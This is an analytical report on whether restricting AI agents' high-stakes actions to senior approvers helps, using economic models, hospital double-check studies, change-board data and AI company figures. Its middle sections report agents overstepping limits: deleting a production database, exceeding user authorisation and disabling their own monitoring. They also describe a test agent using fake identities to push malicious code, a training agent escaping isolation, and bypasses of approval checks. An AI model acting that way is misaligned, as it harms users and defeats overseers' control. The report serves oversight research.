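# Whether restricting high-stakes AI actions to senior approvers improves decisions

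## What senior approval is and how it could help or harm

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out actions, such as running commands or sending payments, as well as producing text. Suppose an agent fixing a fault in a company's booking software asks to delete a production database, the live store of customers' reservations. Under senior approval, only a few people, whom the company has chosen for their rank or a special credential, can approve or refuse the request. Courts, police forces, air forces, hospitals and banks all use some version of this practice, and companies that let AI agents act on their own have to decide whether to do the same.

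In a similar real case, nobody had the chance to approve or refuse the deletion. In April 2026, an agent working for PocketOS, an American firm that makes software for car rental companies, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a storage volume holding the production database. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder's account in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. Writing for PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explained that Railway delayed deletions made through its dashboard by 48 hours but immediately carried out those made through its programming interface. Railway recovered the data and extended the delay to both routes. A bypass is a route by which an action goes ahead without the approval normally required.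 Some bypasses are deliberate, such as emergency exceptions, and others are gaps like this one. If an action goes through a bypass, it makes no difference who the approver is.

### Approval, rank and credentials

In the database request, the agent is the proposer, the person or AI agent that asks to take an action. The approver is the person or automated check whose consent the action needs. A company could use at least three rules to decide who the approver is. It could accept approval from anyone other than the proposer, including an immediate colleague. It could require approval from the head of engineering. Or it could require approval from an engineer of any rank who has passed a test in restoring databases.

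People tend to use "senior sign-off" for both approval by rank and approval by tested skill, though the two kinds of approver may lack different things. The head of engineering may not have restored a database for ten years, while the tested engineer may not know about a contract that obliges the company to keep the records. This report calls both senior approvers because there are few of them, which means requests will queue under either rule. An approval tier is a class of actions that all need the same kind of approval. A company might put deletions of live data in one tier and restarts of a test server in another.

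Keeping the rules apart also matters when interpreting evidence. If a company that had no approvals starts sending deletions to the head of engineering and bad deletions become rarer, the improvement may come entirely from having a second person look. Measuring the effect of seniority requires comparing senior approvers with ordinary ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists two conditions for whoever oversees an agent, neither of which is rank. The overseer should have the expertise to evaluate the output and should not benefit from its approval. A head of engineering with a launch date to meet could both lack that expertise and benefit from the approval.

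### What seniority might add and what it might cost

The best argument for senior approval is that senior people have a broader view of the organisation. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, observe that firms have traditionally centralised decisions that affect other divisions, such as advertising or bargaining with unions, and left purchasing and manufacturing to the divisions themselves. Deleting a shared database also affects other divisions. Senior approval also makes a named person accountable for the decision, which gives that person a reason to examine the request before approving it. Some of the benefit may go unrecorded, because a proposer who has to defend a deletion to the head of engineering may find a reversible repair and never submit the request. Customers and courts may also accept an irreversible act more readily from someone with the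 authority to order it, which can be valuable even where the decision itself is no better.

But senior approvers may rubber-stamp requests, which means approving them without an examination that could have changed the answer. They have many other duties, and the requests keep coming. Waiting for approval also slows work, and the delay can cause harm when the action is a repair.

A less obvious harm comes from information distance, which is how much the proposer or the people on the spot know that the approver doesn't. It can be large even when the approver is sitting at the keyboard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble between AI agents and users' files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.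 An executive who sees a one-line summary of that prompt knows even less than the person at the keyboard.

The remaining worry, that proposers take less care when they expect somebody else to check, is popular but has limited evidence behind it. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, ran two laboratory experiments in which people searched simulated mammograms for rare targets, alone or as the first or second of two inspectors. In the experiment where neither inspector saw the other's marks, neither put in less effort than people working alone. In earlier studies of materials testing and chemical quality control that Cymek reviews, the people who went first also kept up their effort. In interviews, however, hospital staff have described a loss of individual responsibility when a second check follows. All of this evidence is about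 people, and it doesn't settle whether an AI agent proposes more freely when it expects a reviewer.

### The value of an approval

These gains and losses fit into one expression. Per proposal, an approval requirement is worth

p·c·H − (1−p)·f·B − D − R

where

- p is the share of proposals that are harmful;
- c is the catch rate, the share of harmful proposals that the approver stops;
- H is the harm avoided each time the approver stops one;
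- f is the share of sound proposals that the approver refuses;
- B is the benefit lost by each such refusal;
- D is the cost of delay, averaged over all proposals;
- R is the cost of the reviewer's time and attention.

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) had already weighed the same two errors, accepting bad projects and rejecting good ones, against the cost of evaluating projects more thoroughly.

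Some invented figures give a feel for it. Let one deletion request in a hundred be harmful, let a bad deletion cost $200,000, and let the approver catch half. The first term is then $1,000. If the approver also refuses 5% of sound requests at a loss of $400 each, that takes off about $20, and $100 of delay plus $80 of the reviewer's time leaves a gain of $800 per request. Now send the same approver requests to delete temporary files, where a mistake costs $500. The first term shrinks to $2.50 and each approval loses nearly $200. (The tiers worked out later for a whole fleet of agents rest on this contrast.)

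The case for using a senior approver depends on how much more harm they would prevent than a colleague, and how much more their review would cost. If a colleague catches 50% of harmful deletions and the head of engineering catches 60%, the extra ten percentage points are worth $200 per request in this example. If the head's busier schedule and higher salary add more than $200 per request in delay and staff costs, the colleague is the better approver, even though the head has better judgement.

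The expression treats p, the harmful share of proposals, as fixed, but an approval rule may change it. If the rule changes the share from p₀ to p₁, the sum should include (p₀ − p₁)·H and use p₁ in place of p elsewhere. The added term counts harmful proposals that are never submitted as a gain and extra ones caused by carelessness as a loss. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposals would be harmful without a check. If an approver catches 30% of harmful proposals, but proposers relax and submit 15 of them, the approver stops 4.5 on average and 10.5 get through, which leaves the company slightly worse off even though it paid for a check.

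### Approvals in series

Many organisations require a senior approver's consent in addition to an ordinary approver's. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, analysed how such arrangements combine people's errors. They call a structure a hierarchy if a project needs every approver's consent, and a polyarchy if it needs only one. Suppose each approver passes 90% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones, and that 1,000 proposals arrive, 50 of them bad.

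| Arrangement | Good passed | Bad passed | Good passed, of 950 | Bad passed, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 90% | 20% | 855 | 10 |
| Two independent screens, both must agree | 81% | 4% | about 770 | 2 |
| Three independent screens, all must agree | 72.9% | 0.8% | about 693 | 0.4 |
| Two independent screens, either suffices | 99% | 36% | about 941 | 18 |
| Two screens, the second defers to the first | 90% | 20% | 855 | 10 |

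Two screens pass 81% of good proposals (0.9 × 0.9) and 4% of bad ones (0.2 × 0.2). Each added screen stops more bad proposals but also rejects more good ones, and the number of good proposals lost for each bad one stopped keeps rising. The first screen stops 40 bad proposals and rejects 95 good ones. The second stops 8 more bad ones and rejects about 85 more good ones. Even ignoring reviewers' time and delays, the second screen is worthwhile only if a harmful action does nearly eleven times as much harm as a sound one does good. That may well be true of deleting a production database, but it won't be true of most of what an agent does in a day.

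The figures in the second row depend on the senior approver judging independently of the first. A senior approver who passes whatever the first approver passed doesn't change the outcome, and the organisation incurs D and R again. One who examines a quarter of the cases and approves the rest lets through 16% of bad proposals instead of 4%.

People checking someone else's work can easily come to defer to it. In Cymek's other experiment, the second inspectors could see the first inspectors' marks, and they searched the images for significantly less time. The pairs still found more targets than people working alone, so the second check still had some value. Double-checking looks less effective in hospitals. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses in a children's hospital give 5,140 doses of medicine. Hospital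 policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses made an independent check on 1% of them and a "primed" check, in which one nurse passed on information that could sway the other, on 92.5%. Where the policy applied, double-checking had no significant association with fewer errors, although each check took 6.4 minutes. Errors were less likely when nurses chose to double-check without being required to. Because the study was observational, that last result may reflect which nurses and doses were involved, but it fits the idea that people check more closely when they themselves have doubts.

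An ethnography of children's wards, *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, found the same habit where a rule required two signatures. One nurse explained that the dose "was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, proposes that the second nurse work from the original order and look at the colleague's result only after finishing. For the database, the senior approver would look up what the volume contains before reading the agent's reasons for deleting it.

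Approving last is also difficult because bad proposals are rarer by then. In the table's example, 5% of the proposals reaching the first screen are bad, compared with about 1.2% (10 of 865) of those reaching the second. Research on baggage screening and mammography, which Cymek summarises, has found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Better screening at the earlier stages makes bad proposals even rarer for the most senior approver, and so worsens this problem.

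### Formal and real authority

Deference can also be rational, as Aghion and Tirole explain. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior holds formal authority by contract or by law, but real authority goes to whoever has the information. This is because a superior who knows little about the options does best, on average, to accept the proposal of a subordinate who knows more and wants roughly the same things.

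In their model, a superior and a subordinate each study a set of possible projects. The superior learns the payoffs with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. An informed superior picks the project she prefers, which is worth B to her. An uninformed superior accepts the project an informed subordinate prefers, which is worth a fraction α of B to her on average. Her expected return, before the cost of her own effort, is E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B. The superior has the formal right to decide in every case, but if E is 0.1 and e is 0.8, she actually decides in only 10% of them. The subordinate decides in 72%, and in the remaining 18% neither knows enough and nothing happens.

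Closer supervision can lower the superior's return, because the subordinate works harder at finding good projects when he expects his choice to stand, so e falls as E rises. If α is 0.9 and e is proportional to the chance that the superior stays out, raising E from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers her return from about 0.75 B to 0.69 B. Aghion and Tirole limit this argument to choices whose merits nobody knows beforehand. When both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, more monitoring improves behaviour. An AI agent's requests include both kinds. Copying customer data to an outsider is known in advance to be wrong, while deleting a storage volume may be a mistake or the right repair.

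Senior approvers ordinarily work under several of the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. One is overload, because each extra subordinate makes it harder to attend to any of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents by contrasting a filter that sends a human reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, where a malicious action can go unnoticed among hundreds of harmless ones. Another is urgency, because a superior has less reason to investigate thoroughly when a project will soon lose its value. Aghion and Tirole also show that a subordinate whose aims differ from the superior's may withhold information if she has the last word, because a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule him. Centralising a decision can therefore widen the information gap it was meant to narrow.

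An uninformed approver still has some influence. In a variant of the model where one of the plausible projects would lose money, the superior can refuse to sign until the subordinate shows that his proposal is not that one. Similarly, the head of engineering who knows nothing about the volume can refuse to sign without evidence of a tested backup.

Aghion and Tirole also describe an intermediate arrangement called contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without asking, and the superior evaluates the action later and reverses it only if letting it stand would cause a greater loss than reversing it. This is a form of after-the-fact review, which means examining all or a sample of the actions already taken. It works only if actions can be reversed, and Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions makes deleting a database reversible.

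### Recognising a rubber stamp

A 98% approval rate is not enough to show whether an approver is a rubber stamp. The refusal rate, the share of all proposals that an approver turns down, equals p·c + (1−p)·f, where p is the share of proposals that are harmful, c is the share of harmful proposals refused, and f is the share of sound proposals refused. It therefore depends on both the approver's skill and the quality of the proposals. Suppose two companies each receive 1,000 proposals, 20 of them harmful. If one approver refuses only the 20 harmful proposals, and the other approves those but refuses 20 sound ones, both approve 98%. Counting how often superiors overrule subordinates has another flaw, which Aghion and Tirole point out. Subordinates don't propose projects that they know will not go through. A feared and careful approver may therefore have very little left to refuse.

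Planted proposals measure the catch rate directly. Someone inserts a request that a careful approver should refuse, ensures that approving it has no effect, and records the decision. Airport security does this with fake threat images, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends planting known errors in agents' output for the same purpose. A 97% approval rate for a coding agent's prompts could mean that nearly all the proposals were sound or that approvers were missing bad ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) points to the second explanation, reporting that only 13.6% of 1,053 testers caught a planted dangerous command. Planted proposals have to resemble real harmful ones, and there have to be enough of them. An approver who catches 10 out of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Planting them frequently also makes bad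 proposals more common, which may increase the attention the test is meant to measure.

Reading times are easier to collect, but they are mostly useful for detecting rubber-stamping, not for ruling it out. Nobody can examine a 400-line script in four seconds, so a run of such approvals is strong evidence of rubber-stamping, but keeping the window open for ten minutes is weak evidence that the approver read the script. Moderately short times are ambiguous. Cymek's second inspectors, who could see their partners' marks, spent less time than the first inspectors but found about as many targets, with fewer false alarms.

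Comparing what happens when similar proposals go to senior and ordinary approvers gives the most informative evidence for choosing between them, but this evidence is also the hardest to get. If requests are assigned at random, both groups face the same p. Suppose the senior group refuses 10% and the ordinary group 2%. Less harm per thousand proposals submitted to the senior group would show that its extra refusals prevented harm, whereas equal harm would suggest that they fell mostly on sound requests. Without random assignment, the comparison misleads because organisations send their most dangerous proposals to their most senior people, who can then see more harm than other approvers even if they make better decisions.

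## How the actions of AI agents are approved today

The user of an AI agent usually approves or rejects its individual actions by answering an on-screen prompt. Company leaders decide on a few much larger steps, such as releasing a new model from the research environment. Some rules fall between the two, such as Amazon's reported rule on sign-off by senior engineers. There is plenty of data on how users answer prompts, but AI companies publish very little about how often their leaders refuse approval.

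### How users answer permission prompts

A coding agent passes its commands to a program called a harness, which carries them out on the user's computer and can ask for permission first. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* compares six harnesses, three of which ask before changing a file in the user's project. Refusing a request doesn't always stop the action. In 77 of the paper's 290 reports of trouble, the rules covered the harness's own file tools but not shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. If a user blocked a deletion through the file tool, the agent could still delete the file with a shell command.

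Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since people were describing their own habits.

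Of the same people, about 77% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. Nearly a quarter would never let an agent delete anything. This means many developers already sort actions into rough tiers in their heads, even when the harness presents every request in the same way.

Nine of the 18 interviewees held senior positions, though Salerno and colleagues don't compare them with the rest. One of the nine complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of a faster tool, and sometimes turned the prompts off altogether. We can't generalize from one person to all senior developers, but there is no obvious reason why seniority would make people less prone to boredom.

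Usage records look worse than the survey. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover all code in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. In these cases, the approvers themselves created the bypass to escape the volume of requests.

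However, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits before starting work. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, and refusing it wastes little work because the agent hasn't acted yet. People turn down plans because they prefer another approach or because they explained the task badly, and few of those plans would have done serious harm, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch harmful plans. But it does show that these users will read and refuse requests that are rare and that they can understand.

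In an experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues describe, policies that users wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. The 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions under one of these three systems. Writing policies based on consequences could have let people decide once instead of approving each action, but participants mostly chose "ask" as their rule. This postponed the decision until the agent was about to act, and people then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

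### A dangerous command among the prompts

To measure the catch rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also tested auto mode, its automated check on the agent's actions, on the same commands.

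The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the check stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The right-hand column of decisions shows what a person adds to the check. The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped six of them, about 5%. If their catches had been independent of the check's, they would have stopped 13.6%, or about 16. The shortfall is larger than chance would usually produce, which suggests that the commands that got past the check were also harder than average for people. Multiplying the two miss rates together would therefore overstate the combined safety. Together, the check and the testers stopped 943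 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

Whether stopping these extra commands justifies the effort depends on how much harm they would do. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and that a person reads everything the check allows. At the testers' rate, that person would stop one extra dangerous command in about every 175,000 commands. At five seconds per command, this would take roughly 240 hours, or $24,000 at $100 an hour. That would be worth spending to save a production database worth $200,000, but not to save a temporary file.

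The left-hand column matters more for deciding who should have final approval. If the testers had been able to release whatever the check blocked, and had made the same choices, they would have released 800 of the 937 commands. Real users would probably release fewer, because a warning that the check had blocked a command might make them look again, and the testers saw no such warning. Still, a company that lets a hurried person overrule a good automated check can lose most of the check's benefit. Anthropic designed the check never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

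Early in a session the testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands, and after 50 or more prompts they stopped about 5%. The check's rate stayed flat. The number of prompts and the habit of approving them probably made the testers less careful, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the planted prompt's position at random, and long sessions may have differed in other ways. Habit formed during the session can't fully explain the approvals, since five testers in six approved the dangerous command even when they saw it early. Some may already have had the habit, and others may not have understood what the command would do.

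Other testers may sensibly not have cared, because they were working outside their own code and had no stake in the result. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of developers said they grant permission more readily in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who approves a destructive command on a disposable machine is acting much like those developers, and might be more careful with an employer's database, so 13.6% may be too low for real work. It may also be too high, because people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated.

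The experiment shows what happens to approvers who face a stream of mostly harmless requests. It doesn't test the effect of seniority, because Anthropic did not choose the testers for seniority or compare ranks. A head of engineering could do far better than the testers if they received three requests a week, but they would have no evident protection against the same decline if they received 300 a day. Anthropic was also testing its own product against the alternative it wanted to replace, using commands it chose, and it doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

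Users refuse 3% of prompts in ordinary use. Even if 1% of all prompts contained a dangerous command and users caught 13.6% of those, the catches would account for only 0.14 of the three percentage points. Nearly all refusals would then concern something else, such as a clumsy or unwanted step, so a company that counted every refusal as a disaster averted would greatly overestimate how many it had averted.

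Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment, and here the users did have a stake in the outcome. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may do different work. The percentages also leave out unflagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode than with manual approval, auto mode's share of harmful sessions would look smaller than it is.

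### What the automated check gets wrong

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system of approval tiers. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead at once. So do edits inside the project, because the user can inspect and reverse them later. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. Its first stage is quick and leans towards blocking, and its second reasons more carefully about whatever the first has flagged. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

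The second stage reduces bad refusals but increases bad approvals. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. But the share of overeager actions that got through, where the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 examples, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. People had caught some of these examples, which came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards.

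In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented to the action. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) describes two cases where agents themselves made a similar error, taking routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

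Senior approval is poorly suited to this kind of mistake. The user who typed "clean up" knows what they meant, but the head of engineering would have to infer it from the same record as the classifier, and this is the inference that is hard to make with a classifier. The user is probably the better approver, if asked specifically whether they meant to overwrite the history.

The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes everything else, including the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't argue the classifier into approving. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the results of its commands, the classifier did worse on the test of overeager actions. By contrast, a senior approver typically receives a persuasive summary and few of the underlying commands.

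Better information about the surroundings helped. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and showed Anthropic some of the attacks that the classifier missed. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier without changing its authority, mainly by giving it more information about what it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on both the attacks that Anthropic had seen and those that Apollo had kept back.

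How much an approver can improve decisions also depends on the agent proposing the actions. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested agents against hidden instructions in web pages and other material. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed the attacker 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer in place. Anthropic's latest models followed the attacker in only 0.09% of attempts on average without a check, so a check could hardly improve on that. The test is a poor guide to how the products rank, because the attackers had developed their methods against an older Anthropic model and the test used an artificial browser connection. But it illustrates why a check that is valuable for one agent may be almost useless for another.

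Despite its results, Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, and it describes auto mode as no substitute for "careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The testers' results concern ordinary review, however, and Anthropic offers no measurement of how often people review production changes carefully before approving them.

### A maintainer who refused

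An approver did much better in an incident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running agents through simulated hacking exercises with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It used invented identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes go in, to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

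According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, a university student helped the maintainer by spotting the problem and posting a warning. The agent disputed the warning from two accounts, and the student began to doubt the finding. The student then ran the code in an isolated environment, used an AI model to help assess it and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request on security grounds.

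One refusal isn't enough to estimate a catch rate. Still, this case has an advantage over most success stories because AISI went back through all 122 runs and would probably have found a similar attempt that succeeded. The conditions were also very different from those facing Anthropic's testers. The maintainer was the project's developer, so the person with the authority to decide also knew the code first-hand. The request came from a stranger, and somebody outside the exchange had observed what the code did when it ran.

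The invented identities matter for any rule that counts approvals. A second account claimed to have reviewed the code independently and recommended it. To an approver who relies on the opinions of others, this would have looked like two successive checks when there had been none. The agent also tried to obtain login details that would have let it approve the change itself, bypassing even a careful maintainer. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

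As remedies, AISI is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, and it now requires a positive justification before anyone gives an agent internet access in a test. With the second change, a person decides once, beforehand, what the agent can reach, instead of deciding on each of its many actions. Leaders of AI companies make this kind of decision about whole models.

### Who signs off at the AI companies

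Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether to release a model. Before that decision, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews evidence about the model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose an alternative. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

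The group has no veto. Under the framework, leadership can decide without the group's participation, and it appoints the group's chair and, for one-year terms, its members. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the chief executive has formal authority and the group may have much of the real authority, because it has studied the evidence. How much it has depends on whether the chief executive usually follows its advice, which outsiders can't observe. The chief executive also has an obvious interest in releasing products, which is hard to reconcile with the condition in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an overseer should not benefit from approving.

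These reviews concern enormous harms. The Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The harm from a deleted customer database would fall far below both thresholds. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, requires a written justification when the company accepts a risk, and refers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides.

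The rules are changing. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. This would require approval during training as well as at the end.

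In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that a safety review of both the model and its safeguards must be passed before each move to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and the board's committee oversees them. The move to internal deployment is a large step because the model gains access to the internet, staff messages and OpenAI's own source code.

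After that approval, other checks handle the individual actions. OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models generate in internal use, and it generally requires staff who use its coding agent to turn on an automatic reviewer, which sends risky-looking operations back to the user. People could hardly review every action themselves, since one research project used 10,000 agents at once and training involves huge numbers of operations that no person examines individually. A senior approver's decision about the model therefore covers millions of later actions that the approver will never see, and its quality depends on the accuracy of the predictions behind it.

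A recent incident gives some idea of how quickly people can step in when a prediction fails. On September 20, an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI now has a central control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control doesn't shorten the time people need to decide whether to give that order.

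Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also reserved the largest decisions for senior people. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and informed the board. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, internal governance bodies made the equivalent decision. Both companies revise these documents often, so the details may have changed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists internal and external oversight and conditions for halting development among the features it identifies across the industry.

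Companies' written promises are therefore fairly easy to study. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, including how each company governs its risks. It is much harder to learn how often reviews lead to a refusal or delay. Neither of OpenAI's frameworks gives a refusal rate or promises to publish one. Under the 2025 framework, the advisory group's decisions go into internal records, and employees can request a summary of them. OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning for major deployments, so the public learns most about the models that passed.

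OpenAI has disclosed some delays. In August 2026 it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. It also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after the agent reached the outside chatbot. These costly decisions show that senior people there will sometimes stop work. But the September halt followed a failure, and the August announcement came after the Hugging Face break-in. We can't tell from either how often reviewers in a routine review turn down a model that its developers want to move forward, or how many such requests there were.

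Leaders' refusal rates, like users' approval rates, wouldn't show on their own whether the reviews work. A company could test its leaders as Anthropic tested its users, by giving them a realistic but seriously flawed safety report and recording whether they notice the flaw. Leaders see so few real cases that even a handful of these tests would add a lot to what is known about how often they catch flaws. OpenAI's 2025 framework, however, gave safety drills a lower priority than continual attacks on the safeguards themselves.

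## Change boards and senior sign-off in software

Software departments sent risky changes to senior people for approval long before AI agents could propose any. Many use a change advisory board, a group that assesses, authorises and schedules proposed changes to live systems. Britain's financial regulator has published figures on how often these boards reject a change and how often changes cause problems.

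### How a change reaches live systems

Suppose a bank wants to change how its mobile app calculates overdraft fees. A developer writes and tests the code, and a colleague usually reads it. Someone then files a change ticket, a formal proposal describing the change. The bank assigns the change to a class, which serves as an approval tier and determines the process it follows. A normal change goes through the bank's full process. A major change, which the bank considers high-risk or high-impact, usually also needs approval from management and the change board. An emergency change, such as a repair during an outage, goes through a faster version with some checks shortened.

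The board often asks more about the circumstances of the change than about the code, such as whether another team is altering the same system that night and how the bank will restore the old version if the fees come out wrong. Once the board agrees, the bank can release the new version to 10% of customers and gradually raise the share if nothing breaks. This limits the harm from a bad change that everyone missed, regardless of who approved it.

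### What a million changes showed

Changes to technology caused 17% of the nearly 1,000 serious incidents that firms reported to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, in 2019, although most firms had told it that they managed change well. The FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) analyses more than a million changes made in 2019. Its main figures come from 23 retail, wholesale and insurance firms.

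Change boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and in some firms the board refused none all year. Of the firms' nearly 68,000 major changes, 3.8% caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes and 1.5% of the roughly 33,000 emergency changes. The FCA questioned whether the boards were an effective check and suggested that many work more like flight control.

The incident rates don't show whether the boards help, because we don't know how often the same changes would have failed without them. The changes that got the most scrutiny went wrong more than twice as often, but firms send changes to a board because those changes are risky. People from the firms told the FCA that major changes fail more often because they are complex and hard to break into smaller pieces.

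The published figures are compatible with the boards having had no effect on the incident rate or a large one. If every major change went to a board and the boards refused exactly 10%, firms proposed about 75,500 changes and the boards refused about 7,500. If the refused changes were no worse than the others, refusing them left the incident rate at 3.8%. If every refused change would have caused an incident, the rate without the boards would have been about 13%, and the boards prevented roughly three-quarters of the incidents.

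The boards that refused nothing are easier to judge, because they approved every harmful proposal they saw as well as every sound one. They probably saw at least one bad proposal, since the average firm in the sample made about 3,000 major changes, and more than 100 of those caused incidents. The boards may still have helped in ways that the approval figures wouldn't show, for example by moving a release away from payday or by making a team nervous enough to test its work properly before the meeting.

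The 1.5% also isn't enough to show that firms can safely shorten their reviews. Firms often make emergency changes while an incident is already open, so staff may not record new problems separately. The FCA also suggests that people may be more alert to risk in an emergency. Emergency changes made up 3–5% of all changes, but almost 20% in some firms. Such a high share could mean that staff were using the emergency category to bypass normal review. It could also mean that old technology needed more urgent repairs, since the FCA found a link between old technology and a high share of emergency changes.

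The boards could also have prevented only some of the incidents. Major changes caused about 2,600, out of a total that the FCA puts at 13,767 in one place and nearly 20,000 in another. On either total, a perfect board that reviewed only major changes would have prevented fewer than a fifth of the incidents. The rest may have been milder on average, but a firm that relies on its board for safety still depends on other checks to prevent most incidents.

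Some of the FCA's findings favour governance, meaning a firm's whole system for deciding on and overseeing changes. Firms whose arrangements were more than a year old had a smaller proportion of incidents than firms with newer ones. Practice with a stable process could explain this. But incidents may also lead to new arrangements, since firms told the FCA that they review their arrangements after studying their failures.

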